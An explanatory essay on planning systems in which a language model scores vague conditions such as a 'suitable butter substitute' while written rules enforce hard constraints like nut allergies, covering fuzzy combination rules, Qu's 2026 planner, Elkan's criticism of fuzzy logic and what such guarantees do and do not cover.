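# Language models as scorers of vague conditions, with explicit rules deciding what is feasible

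## The division of labour between model and rules

Instructions to a computer often mix conditions that a program can test exactly with conditions that can be met to different degrees. "Contains no nuts" is true or false of a recipe, and a few lines of code can check it against the ingredient list. "Uses a suitable substitute for butter" is harder to test, because some substitutes are better than others and there is no fixed point at which one stops being suitable. Several recent systems split the work. A language model scores from 0 to 1 how well the inexact condition applies in the case at hand. A separate program with written rules then allows the action or plan only if it meets all the exact conditions and its score reaches a set minimum.

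In *Fuzzy Categorical Planning* (January 2026), Shuhui Qu of Stanford University put the idea in its present form: "we use the LLM only as a grounding module for graded predicates". Explicit rules check feasibility and make the final decision. Qu was extending a 2025 planner in which every condition either held or failed. That planner handled phrases like "stable enough" poorly. It could refuse an action that fell just short of the cutoff, or it could accept everything above the cutoff and lose the difference between barely adequate and excellent.

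Parts of the design predate Qu's work. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a system in which a language model proposes whole plans, formal verifiers check them for correctness, and other language models may critique their style. Qu added a score that represents the vague condition in the rules' calculations.

### A cake without butter

Qu's test set consists of published recipes with one or more ingredients removed. The system must choose substitutes and rewrite the steps to match. In a similar problem, a cook has no butter for a cake, one guest is allergic to nuts, and the cupboard holds almond butter, margarine and apple sauce.

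A predicate is a condition that can hold of a thing. "Suitable substitute" is a vague predicate, meaning that it has borderline cases and can hold to a greater or lesser degree. A graded score (also called a "membership degree" in the literature) is the number that expresses this degree. Grounding means supplying a predicate's value for a concrete case, and a grounder is a model that does only this. A hard constraint, such as "contains no nuts", must hold whatever the scores are. The checker is the program that applies the written rules. In the cake example, it looks up each ingredient's tags in a food database and rejects any recipe with an ingredient tagged "nut". The acceptance threshold, α, is the lowest score at which a plan passes. If a plan has several steps, a formula first combines their scores into one plan score, and α applies to that.

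With invented scores and α set at 0.75, the three candidates fare as follows.

| Candidate | Suitability score from the model | Nut tag in the database | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margarine | 0.9 | no | accepted |
| Almond butter | 0.8 | yes | rejected by the allergy rule |
| Apple sauce | 0.7 | no | rejected, score below α |

Almond butter fails despite scoring above the threshold. If the host accepts a denser cake and lowers α to 0.65, apple sauce passes but almond butter still fails.

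The separation is less clean in Qu's system than in the table. Qu's prompt for cooking tasks lists dietary constraints alongside flavour and texture as factors for the model to weigh when scoring suitability. The allergy could therefore lower the score for almond butter as well as trigger the rule. This doesn't harm the guest, but it makes the score harder to interpret, because a low score might reflect either how almond butter bakes or the allergy.

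### A score of 0.7 and a chance of 70 per cent

Philosophers widely agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry separates relative borderline cases, which a better method of inquiry could settle, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more accurately would not settle the question. Words such as "good" also leave open which qualities matter and how to weigh them against each other (Égré, 2026, *Vagueness*), and so does "suitable". For example, apple sauce keeps a cake moist but adds no fat, and two competent bakers may weigh those facts differently without either being mistaken.

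Someone who knows everything relevant about apple sauce can still say that it "is suitable to degree 0.7", whereas "this is 70% likely to be suitable" expresses uncertainty from missing information. The second statement would fit an unlabelled tub that is probably good baking margarine but might be a watery spread that would ruin the cake. *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers* retells an old illustration by the fuzzy-systems researcher James Bezdek, in which a person dying of thirst chooses between two bottles. One has 0.9 membership in the class of non-poisonous drinking water and turns out to hold swamp water, which is unpleasant to drink. The other has a 90% probability of being pure water and a 10% probability of being poison, so drinking from it risks death.

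Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, computes the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B alone. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) point out in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* that this does not work for probabilities, because the chance that two events both happen also depends on how they are related. Two conditions that are each 70% probable may hold together with any probability from 40% to 70%. A planner that combines step scores with a fixed formula therefore either treats them as degrees of truth or assumes something about how the steps depend on each other.

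A single number can combine both elements. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, contrasts "Tek is tall", said by someone who knows Tek's height, with "Tom is tall", said by someone who has never seen Tom and can only guess from his parents' height. The philosopher Nicholas Smith proposed that in both cases the degree of belief is the expected degree of truth. Suppose the unlabelled tub is equally likely to hold margarine of suitability 0.9 or a spread of suitability 0.5. Smith's formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same figure as for apple sauce. Keefe rejects the formula because it treats the degree of truth as objective, whereas two people who know Tek's exact height may differ in how ready they are to call him tall.

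The more practical objection for a planner is that the two cases call for different actions, and a checker that receives only "0.7" can't distinguish them. Someone could open the tub and find out, but inspecting the apple sauce further would change nothing. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) gives a related example in which two rational people with identical preferences and the same overall degree of belief decide differently because their degrees of belief come from different sources.

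The epistemic theory of vagueness does not separate vagueness from probability. It holds that "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody knows, and that a score between 0 and 1 is the probability that a given height lies above it. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, follow this theory for words such as "recently". They asked English speakers to rate how well such words fit an event a given time ago, such as a birthday yesterday. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted them as probabilities, though the same ratings could be treated as degrees of truth in fuzzy logic.

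A number from a language model can also be read as either a degree or a probability, and published systems differ in which they choose. Qu intends a degree, and says explicitly that the scores are meant to represent graded meaning, not the model's confidence. The prompt asks for a rating from 0 (completely unsuitable) through 50 (marginal) to 100 (perfect), and the system takes the median of five answers. However, Qu also offers an optional correction that moves the scores toward observed rates of success, which are frequencies and so much closer to probabilities than to degrees of suitability. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) divides the labour in nearly the same way for planning from images, but turns its grounder's raw output values for each true-or-false predicate into probabilities. The planner then looks for one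 plan that works in every state within a selected set of possible states.

*Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that starts with fuzzy scores and ends with what it calls posterior probabilities. It treats each symptom as "a fuzzy predicate with probabilistic weights". The weights depend on words like "mild" in the patient's notes and on similarity to past cases. Fuzzy rules turn them into a strength for each diagnosis, which the system multiplies by how common the disease is. It then rescales the results to sum to one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for posterior probabilities, uses the probability of the symptoms given the disease where this system uses the strength of a fuzzy rule, which is a different quantity. The ranking may still be useful, but the calculation doesn't justify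 reading "0.72" for stable angina as a 72% chance.

A system can keep the two separate. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) is a formal account of systems that join neural networks to logic. It gives each system a logic function, which may be graded, and a separate belief function, which may be probabilistic. In the cake example, the system would record how suitable each possible content of the tub is and, separately, how likely each content is.

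Even a score that is purely a matter of degree needs some standard of correctness. Bennett (2006), in *A Theory of Vague Adjectives Grounded in Relevant Observables*, objected that fuzzy logic offers no objective way to assign its numbers. He preferred to analyse a vague adjective as a set of unstated thresholds on measurable properties, such as height for "tall". A language model can score any ingredient on request, so nobody has to assign the numbers by hand, but this does not answer Bennett's objection.

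### Three ways to divide the work

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary of automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with computing sequences of actions. A state is the set of predicates that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can take place, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. A plan is a list of actions leading from the initial state to the goal. Planners commonly take problems written in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). For the cake, the action "replace butter with margarine" has three preconditions: there is margarine in the house, it has no nut tag, and it is a suitable substitute. Its effect is a recipe that lists margarine. Classical planning needs each precondition to be either true or false, which is hard to decide for suitability.

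The simplest arrangement leaves everything to the model. A user types in the recipe, the missing ingredient and the allergy, and the model returns a revised recipe. In one version that Merler and colleagues tested, the model receives the goal, the available actions and an image of the scene, and writes a full plan. The system carries out the first action and then prompts the model again. People can inspect the prompt, the plan and any reasoning the model writes out, and they can check the finished recipe for nuts, but they can't inspect a threshold for "suitable" because nobody has written one down.

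Under translation, the model writes the problem in a formal language and a solver searches for a plan that satisfies it. Merler and colleagues trace this arrangement to a 2023 system called LLM+P. People can read the entire formal problem before anything happens, and the solver follows it exactly, so the risk is an error in what the model wrote. A typical failure in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) is a specification that reads plausibly but omits a fact needed to reach the goal. The planner then fails, its error report shows where the gap is, and the model makes a small repair. *PDDL-ART* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, counts a different fault, the empty plan, which results when the goal as written is already met at the start.

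Other omissions make a problem easier to solve, and these are more worrying because the solver doesn't fail. If the translation leaves out the allergy, the solver returns a plan that meets every condition it was given but contains almond butter. Vague words also lose their gradations, because translation typically produces true-or-false conditions, as Qu notes. "Suitable" may end up as a list of permitted ingredients that the model drew up.

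Under grounding, people define the predicates, actions and rules beforehand, and the model only fills in values. Merler and colleagues use templates that turn each predicate into a question, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The model answers yes or no from the image, and a standard planner uses the answers to make a plan. The model then checks the preconditions before each action and the effects after it. If it finds a mismatch, the system reads the scene again and makes a new plan. Qu's system works the same way, except that it uses a graded score instead of yes or no for vague predicates. People can inspect the rules, the threshold and every value the model supplied, but not how the model arrived at a value. Because people have to write the predicates, a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as a guest avoiding dairy, is not checked.

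Some systems only partly follow this division. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), PDDL rules determine which actions are possible, the model's next-word probabilities help rank them, and a tree search looks further ahead. Those probabilities are not tied to a named condition that a person could look up. In Fan and colleagues' diagnostic system, the language model grounds symptoms but also proposes diagnostic rules, which enter the rule base once their average score passes a threshold. Physicians can read and edit the rules afterwards, which gives them some control, but less than if they had written the rules themselves.

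### Auditing and control

Qu argues for the split partly because language models plan unreliably on their own. Much of the evidence cited for this dates from 2022 and 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then, so this argument is weaker than it was. The two benefits Qu claims for the design, auditing and control, do not depend on this argument.

The claim that this approach is auditable means that someone can reconstruct a decision from the record. In the cake example, a reader would see that almond butter failed because of its nut tag and that apple sauce scored 0.7, which was 0.05 below the threshold α. The reader would still have to check elsewhere whether 0.7 was a reasonable score and whether the nut tag was right.

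Control means that a person can set the required quality by choosing α, and change it without retraining or rewording anything. This works only if a given α means roughly the same thing from one case to the next. If a replacement model scored every ingredient 0.2 lower, the margarine would be rejected too, even with the same rules and threshold. Qu's experiments measured how often plans passed the checks and how closely the rewritten recipes matched reference texts. They did not measure whether an auditor could find a bad decision from the record, or whether the same plans would pass at the same α after a change of model.

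## Theory: joining graded scores to hard checks

### Scoring a plan step by step

Qu's planner describes each situation by a state with four parts: the resources at hand, the progress so far, the logical constraints in force and the time available. For the cake, the resources could be 250 g of margarine and one oven, the progress a batter that still lacks its fat, the constraint "contains no nuts", and the time an afternoon that ends at five. Resources, constraints and time are hard limits. The planner drops any action that would use more margarine than there is, add an ingredient with a nut tag or run past five, even if the action has a high graded score.

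The model's output is partly random, so each graded score is the median of five answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model rates margarine 85, 90, 40, 95 and 90 out of 100. The median is 90, which is rescaled to 0.9, while the average would be only 80 because of the single 40. The median protects against one or two stray answers, but not against an error in most of the five.

A combination rule (a "t-norm" in fuzzy logic) then turns the step scores into a plan score. Qu uses the rule named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If the plan has scored a so far and the next action scores b, the new plan score is max(0, a + b − 1). The plan starts at 1, and an action that scores 0.9 lowers the plan score by 0.1, unless the score reaches 0 first. After n steps, the plan score is the sum of the step scores minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative.

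With invented scores, a plan for the cake could run as follows.

| Step | Step score | Plan score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the butter with margarine | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Use a little less milk, because this margarine holds more water | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Bake for five minutes longer | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Top the cake with jam in place of buttercream | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With α at 0.75, the three-step plan passes the planner's final test and the four-step plan fails, even though each of its steps scores at least 0.90. The host could leave the cake plain, look for a better topping, or lower α.

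*A Category-Theoretic Approach to Neural-Symbolic Task Planning with Bidirectional Search* (Qu, Wang and Law, 2025) describes the planner that Qu later extended. In that planner, a language model proposes each action and writes out the resulting state. Qu's 2026 paper instead takes candidate substitutes from a database, but it doesn't explain what writes the new state after an action.

### Joining two half-plans

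Both planners search forward from the starting state and backward from the goal. If every state allows ten actions and the plan needs six steps, a forward search may have to examine a million sequences, while two three-step searches examine about a thousand each. The planners use a learned estimate of distance to choose pairs of states that are close enough to be worth joining. The estimate only guides the search and is not used to decide whether to accept a plan.

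Two halves of a plan can each be feasible and still not fit together, so the planner checks the join. Qu and colleagues call this check a "pullback", a term from category theory. It requires one merged state whose resources satisfy both halves, in which both sets of logical constraints hold, and whose time window lies inside both windows. The state must also be a valid stage of progress that connects to both halves. If the first half leaves 100 g of margarine after the batter and the second half needs 150 g for icing, the join fails. Suppose instead that there is enough margarine. If the first half has the cake cool between 3.30 and 4.30, and the second half must start icing between 3.00 and 4.00, the merged plan can start icing between 3.30 and 4.00.

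The backward search also needs a minimum score for the steps before the last one. If the last step scores a and the whole plan must score at least b, the Łukasiewicz rule requires the earlier steps to score at least 1 − a + b together. For example, when b is 0.7, the earlier steps must score at least 0.75 if the last step scores 0.95, and at least 0.90 if it scores 0.8.

Qu's formula goes wrong when a state offers both of these last steps. It takes the larger requirement, 0.90, because a plan needs only one good way to continue, but that reason supports the smaller requirement, 0.75. A first half with a score of 0.80 could continue with the better step and finish at 0.75, safely above α, yet the formula rejects it at the join. Adding a poor option to a state also raises the requirement, which it shouldn't, since the planner can ignore that option. Replacing the maximum with a minimum fixes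 both problems.

The formula's second problem is that it caps every requirement at 1. If the target is 0.7 and the only available last step scores 0.6, the first half would need 1 − 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.1, which is impossible. The cap lowers this to 1, so a first half made entirely of perfect steps appears good enough, even though the finished plan would score only 0.6. Qu describes the requirement as a sufficient condition, but it is sufficient only when the step's own score is at least as high as the target. For a step score a and target b, the capped expression min(1, 1 − a + b) is a standard one in fuzzy logic (the "residuum"), but it gives the highest score the first half can have while the whole plan stays at or below b, rather than the score needed to reach b.

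Neither mistake lets a substandard plan through, because the planner computes the finished plan's score from its steps and compares it with α, and the plan with 0.6 fails that test. The test can't correct the first mistake, because the planner doesn't apply it to plans rejected at the join. The forward search might still find such a plan by going all the way to the goal on its own, but this would lose the time that searching from both ends was meant to save. Qu's paper doesn't establish whether the program behind the experiments used the formula as printed, so it's unclear whether this lowered the reported success rates.

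### Three combination rules

Two other common rules are the product rule, which multiplies the step scores, and the minimum rule (also called the Gödel rule), which takes the lowest one. The three rules differ sharply on a plan in which every step scores 0.8.

| Number of steps | Łukasiewicz | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

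Under the Łukasiewicz rule, the score reaches 0 at the fifth step, and after that mediocre and terrible plans get the same score. Qu chose the rule partly because losses add up linearly, which makes them easy to follow, and partly because it has a simple formula for working backward. But a plan with one step at 0.3 and five perfect steps scores 0.3, while a plan with six steps at 0.8 scores 0, even though many cooks would prefer the second plan.

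The choice between the Łukasiewicz and product rules matters little for demanding thresholds. For a plan with six equally scored steps to reach 0.7, each step must score 0.95 under Łukasiewicz and about 0.94 under product. The minimum rule differs more from both, because it counts only the worst step's loss instead of every loss. Under all three rules, a plan can't score higher than its worst step, so every step must score at least α for the plan to reach a threshold of α.

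Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, gives the limits for two events with probabilities a and b: the probability that both happen is at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most the smaller of a and b. If the step scores were probabilities of success, the Łukasiewicz rule would therefore give the lowest possible probability that both steps succeed, the minimum rule would give the highest, and the product rule would be correct when the steps are independent. Qu intends the scores as degrees, so this doesn't justify the choice of rule. But if someone used Qu's optional correction to move the scores toward observed success rates, and the corrected scores were accurate, the plan score would be a lower limit on the probability that every step works.

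The same rules can combine several conditions at one point in a plan. *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier* (2025) uses a t-norm to merge the degrees to which a partial plan satisfies its constraints, and the result guides a language-model planner's search. A symbolic verifier gives feedback on whether the constraints hold.

### Keeping long plans above the threshold

The Łukasiewicz rule adds up the losses from each step, so it rejects many long plans whose steps are all reasonable. With α at 0.7, a plan can lose at most 0.3 in total. Three steps that average 0.9 just pass, but six such steps score 0.4 and ten score 0. Qu offers several remedies, and the two most important change what α means.

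One remedy is to merge a run of related steps into one larger step. The planner then asks the model to score the merged step, or uses an observed success rate if there is one. Merging helps only when the model gives a group a higher score than the Łukasiewicz rule would. For example, six steps scored at 0.8 each can be merged into two groups of three. If the model rates each group 0.85, the plan scores 0.70 and passes. If the rule supplied the group scores instead, each group would get 0.4 and the plan would still get 0, because the rule gives the same result however the steps are grouped.

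The model might be right, because three slightly imperfect steps don't always make a seriously imperfect result, and a judgement of the whole group can take that into account. But the plan score now depends on how someone groups the steps, and the record contains two scores instead of six, so a reader can no longer see which step was weak. If the whole plan were merged into one group, the model alone would judge the plan. In Qu's tests, switching merging off reduced the planner's performance more than any other change.

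Qu also allows α to vary with the importance of the task and the length of the plan. The planner takes a base value from presets such as "casual" and "critical" and multiplies it by one factor for importance and another for length. Qu doesn't give the base values or the factors, and announces a comparison of fixed and adjusted thresholds but doesn't report it. Accepting any plan whose steps average 0.9 would require a threshold of 0.7 for three steps, 0.4 for six and 0 for ten.

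A threshold of this kind measures average quality per step. It no longer limits the total loss or sets a useful minimum for single steps. A plan with one very poor substitute at 0.4 and two perfect steps scores 0.4 and fails a threshold of 0.7. If the cook adds three more perfect steps, such as lining the tin, the score stays at 0.4 but the threshold drops to 0.4, so the plan passes with the same poor substitute. A separate minimum for each step would prevent this, but Qu's planner has none.

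The optional correction toward observed success rates is also meant to help with long plans, by raising scores that were too low. It does not change the combination rule or α, but the same α may admit different plans once the scores change.

### The rule that people seem to follow

The minimum rule needs no remedy for long plans, and there is some evidence that it matches how people use vague words. In *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024) recruited 295 people online and excluded 13 for contradictory or incomplete answers. Each participant saw eight items with their measurements, such as eight students and their heights, and used sliders to rate how well one adjective applied to each. They then rated four sentences about the same items, for example that two named students are tall, or that all the students in some group are.

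With this design, the researchers could predict each person's rating of a combined sentence from that person's own ratings of its parts. Someone who rates student A as tall to degree 0.8 and student B to degree 0.6 should rate "A and B are tall" at 0.6 under the minimum rule, 0.48 under the product rule and 0.4 under the Łukasiewicz rule. The minimum rule came closest overall on the sentences designed as borderline cases. The other two rules did worse than a constant guess of 0.5 on sentences that named three items, but all three did about equally well on sentences that named only two, which is why earlier experiments with simple sentences couldn't distinguish them.

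The result doesn't transfer directly to plans, because every sentence in the experiment applied one adjective to several items on one scale. Cremers and Kalvelyte show that in this case the minimum rule also follows from the epistemic theory of vagueness, on which "tall" has a sharp but unknown cutoff. If the shorter student is above the cutoff, the taller one must be too, so the probability that both are tall is the probability that the shorter one is. Two unrelated adjectives, as in "Ann is tall and rich", have two unknown cutoffs, and the same theory would then favour the product rule. A plan often combines unrelated predicates, for instance when it needs a suitable substitute and a stable enough stack of cake layers. Cremers and Kalvelyte also report that a 2021 study by Douven found no fuzzy rule that accurately predicts how far an object counts as, for example, a "blue vase" from how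 blue it is and how much of a vase it is.

The truth of a sentence also differs from the quality of a result. People may agree that "all these substitutes are suitable" is about as true as its weakest case, and still expect six small compromises to make a worse cake than one. Qu's reason for adding up losses concerns the quality of the result. The experiment is fairly good evidence against reading a Łukasiewicz plan score as the degree to which "every step is suitable" is true, but it provides little evidence about which rule best predicts the quality of a cake.

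### Elkan's criticism and the replies

Reasoning with fuzzy logic was controversial long before language models. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, published the best-known criticism in 1993 and a revised version the following year. He starts from four assumptions: "A and B" has the lower of A's and B's degrees of truth, "A or B" has the higher, "not A" has one minus the degree of A, and logically equivalent statements have the same degree. Elkan proved that if one particular pair of statements counts as logically equivalent, these assumptions allow only two degrees of truth.

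The cake shows how the conflict arises. Suppose it is dense to degree 0.2 and dry to degree 0.4, and consider these two statements:

- It is not the case that the cake is dense and not dry.
- The cake is dry, or it is neither dense nor dry.

In ordinary logic these two statements are equivalent, since each is false only if the cake is dense and not dry. In fuzzy logic, "dense and not dry" has degree min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.2, so the first statement has degree 0.8. "Neither dense nor dry" has degree min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6, so the second has degree max(0.4, 0.6) = 0.6. This difference violates the fourth assumption. Elkan showed that avoiding it for every pair of statements A and B requires B to have either the same degree as A or one minus that degree. Since some statements are plainly true, with degree 1, every other statement must have degree 1 or 0.

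Most replies reject the fourth assumption. In comments printed with Elkan's article in *IEEE Expert*, Hamid Berenji called the theorem irrelevant to fuzzy logic and said that specialists had long known of such results. B. Chandrasekaran, who was more sympathetic, thought it formally reasonable to give up ordinary logical equivalence but expected the resulting system to be hard to work with. *Elkanʹs theoretical argument, reconsidered* (Trillas and Alsina, 2001) finds that fuzzy logic can keep Elkan's equivalence if it gives up the De Morgan laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not". *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* (Dubois and Prade, 1994) defends fixed formulas for all three when the numbers are degrees of truth, but not when they are degrees of uncertainty.

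The theorem doesn't affect Qu's planner, because the planner combines step scores with a single rule and never replaces a statement containing "or" and "not" with an equivalent one.

Elkan's other, more relevant objection is that a fixed rule can't combine uncertain claims correctly, because the right combination depends on what the claims are about. In Elkan's example, the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The minimum rule gives 0.5 for "it is a watermelon", but the figure should be higher because the two pieces of evidence support each other.

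Steps in a plan can interact too. Replacing butter with margarine and eggs with apple sauce might each score 0.9 in an otherwise normal cake but ruin it together. The Łukasiewicz rule combines two scores of 0.9 into 0.8, whatever the ingredients are. Qu's design partly addresses this by having the model score each action in the current state. The score for the apple sauce can then take into account that the butter is already gone, and might drop to 0.5. This only works if the model detects the interaction. It also risks counting a loss twice, because the model may lower its score for damage to the cake that the rule already subtracted one step earlier.

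Elkan also searched more than 1.3 million abstracts and found no expert system in actual use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. Almost all the successful uses of fuzzy logic were controllers for devices such as camcorders and car transmissions. These controllers typically had fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20, didn't use one rule's conclusion as another's premise, and were repeatedly tuned against observed performance. Elkan thought these features explained their success, and expected trouble in larger systems.

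Berenji replied that so few rules are enough because the predicates are fuzzy, and pointed to controllers with several levels, including one for a helicopter. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects the distinction between controllers and expert systems, but adds that supporters of fuzzy logic still have to show why it is a good model of vagueness. Qu's planner is closer to the systems Elkan worried about than to the controllers, because it chains scores through many steps and has little to tune against results apart from α and the optional correction.

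### Vetoes and multiplication

A hard constraint in Qu's planner rules out any option that violates it, whereas an influential earlier design treated feasibility as one more score. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a set of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". Given an instruction, a language model supplied the probability of each skill's description as the next step. A second learned model estimated the probability that the robot would succeed at the skill from where it was. SayCan multiplied the two probabilities, carried out the skill with the highest product, added it to the prompt and repeated this until the highest-scoring option was "done".

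The feasibility estimate greatly improved SayCan's plans. Human raters judged that SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions, but only 67% when it used the language model's score alone. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, on the 11 instructions that tested whether the robot took account of its current situation, such as a task that was already partly done. The feasibility estimate caused 35% of SayCan's errors, and the language model caused the rest. These figures come from a 2022 model, and later models would probably make fewer of the language errors.

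Multiplying usefulness by feasibility lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.60 for usefulness and 0.10 for feasibility, for a product of 0.060. "Find a sponge" might score 0.06 and 0.90, for a product of 0.054. The robot would therefore try to pick up a sponge it can't see. A written rule that the robot can pick up only objects in view would remove that option, provided the system correctly recognised what was in view. SayCan also has no counterpart to α, so it takes the highest-scoring option even if every option scores poorly.

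Multiplication is still reasonable for some kinds of feasibility. Whether a gripper will hold a wet can is a matter of chance and hard to write a rule for, and a robot can often try again. An allergy is different, because the rule is easy to state and no amount of flavour should outweigh it. SayCan handled exclusions through the language model, like the rest of the instruction, and had trouble with even simple ones such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Ahn and colleagues got better results by having the model write an explanation before scoring the options. A rule that removes apples from the list would enforce the exclusion exactly.

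In later work on robots, *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hierarchical designs, which keep perception, planning and execution in separate modules, from end-to-end designs, in which one model goes directly from images and instructions to movements. A hierarchical design has an obvious place for a veto between planning and execution. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* applies the rules earlier, restricting the model's options while it writes the plan and during the search that follows, so the model doesn't have to work out again at each step which actions are possible. With this help, open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters did substantially better than larger models that chose actions directly from images.

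### Membership functions written in advance

A system can also get graded scores without a language model. Fuzzy systems traditionally use a membership function, a fixed formula or curve that converts a measurement into a degree. For butter substitutes, someone could decide that a fat content of 80% or more is fully suitable and 40% or less is unsuitable, with the score rising in a straight line between them. A spread with 60% fat would then score 0.5 every time, so the system wouldn't need to take the median of five queries. Bennett's objection that fuzzy numbers have no objective basis also applies to this curve, but anyone can see the curve and argue about it. However, "suitable" also depends on flavour, texture and the recipe, and each of these would need its own measurement and curve, whereas a language model can score even an ingredient that nobody planned for.

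*Applying Answer Set Programming with Fuzzy Membership Functions* (Ferragina, Galati and colleagues, 2026) describes a quality-control system that decides what to do with damaged screws. Image-analysis software finds the damage, and a clustering method turns features such as its area and shape into degrees for labels like "large". Rules written in a logic programming language combine these degrees by taking the minimum. Another set of curves, shaped by hand, represents "low", "medium" and "high" severity. Fixed cutoffs then turn the results into yes-or-no decisions, so the system discards a screw if its degree for "discard" is at least 0.5.

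One screw with a damaged end scored 0.909 for a functional defect and 0.892 for damage of at least medium seriousness. The system took the minimum, 0.892, and correctly discarded the screw. Ferragina and colleagues point out that the product or Łukasiewicz rule would have kept it. The difference arises before the final combination, when the system combines a degree of 0.020 for "large area" with 0.074 for an elongated shape. The minimum rule gives 0.020 for "high" seriousness, which the hand-drawn curves turn into 0.892 for "medium". The product rule gives about 0.0015, which the same curves turn into about 0.37. Using the product only in the final combination would still give 0.909 × 0.892, or about 0.81.

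The decision is therefore more fragile than one would expect from the value 0.892. If the degree for "large area" had been 0.002 instead of 0.020, the curves would have given about 0.45 for "medium", and the system would have kept a defective screw. A reader can find this weak point from the published curves with a pocket calculator, but would have to query a language model on many slightly different cases to look for a similar one in its scores.

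## Theory: what the guarantee covers and how a wrong value gets past it

### The conditional guarantee

Qu claims that any plan the planner returns satisfies every hard constraint and has a plan score of at least α. The reason is that the planner tests the constraints at every action and every join, and compares the finished plan's score with α before returning it. Qu does not claim that the plan is the best one available.

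These tests use a record of the kitchen and numbers from a model. Stated exactly, the guarantee is that an accepted plan meets the written constraints in the state as recorded, and that its computed score reaches α. If the program has no bugs, this holds however bad the record and the scores are. The host wants something more, namely a cake that is safe for the guests and good enough to serve. That follows only if four further things are true:

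- The recorded state matches the kitchen, so that the tub marked "margarine" does contain margarine.
- The written rules cover every requirement that matters.
- The tags and other facts that the rules use are correct.
- The scores are accurate enough to put the plan on the right side of α, and the combination rule reflects how losses really add up.

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, defend a similar guarantee for puzzles and scheduling. In their design, every answer either passes a rule-based check or comes from a solver that follows the rules, so no answer breaks a written constraint, however unreliable the neural network is. They add a condition for NeurASP, a system in which a network reads the digits in pictures of Sudoku puzzles and a solver fills in the rest. NeurASP satisfies all the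 constraints "given perceived inputs", and its failures come from misread digits.

If the network reads a 3 in a Sudoku as an 8, the solver either returns a valid answer to the wrong puzzle or finds that no answer exists. Finding no answer exposes the mistake, and this can happen because the digits constrain each other. A recipe has much less of this redundancy. A wrong nut tag usually conflicts with nothing else in the record, so the checker doesn't detect it.

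### A language model inside the logic

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a language model as a logic's interpretation function, which assigns truth values to basic statements such as "Valium is a sedative". The logic then determines the values of more complex statements. A model's answers sometimes contradict each other, and in ordinary logic a single contradiction makes every statement provable. They therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about Valium doesn't affect conclusions about ibuprofen.

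For each basic statement, the system asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute the statement. There are four possible combinations of answers.

| Can verify | Can refute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | conflicting evidence |
| no | no | no verdict |

A single true-or-false question would force a choice in the last two cases. But "no verdict" still covers two different situations. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, the model can't judge whether "compound7" is addictive because it has no information about that substance. In another, it neither verifies nor refutes that aspirin is safe for the heart, because low doses protect some patients but cause bleeding in others. The unlabelled tub and the apple sauce differ in the same way, and asking the two questions would not distinguish them.

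The answers must also stay fixed while the system reasons. If the model judged "this margarine is dairy-free" true at one point in a proof and false at another, the proof could reach a conclusion that follows from neither answer. The system therefore asks each question several times and stores the majority answer for later steps to use. Those steps reuse the stored answer even if it is wrong, although a user can clear it when new evidence appears.

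Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound and complete if the language model's answers are stable. Soundness means that whatever the system can derive from a set of premises is true under every interpretation that makes the premises true. Completeness is the converse, that the system can derive everything that is true under all those interpretations. The proof relies on the stored answers being a table of truth values. Earlier work had already established both properties for all such tables, including those filled in by a language model. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not require the values to be correct. Both theorems would hold even if each stored answer had been chosen by a coin flip.

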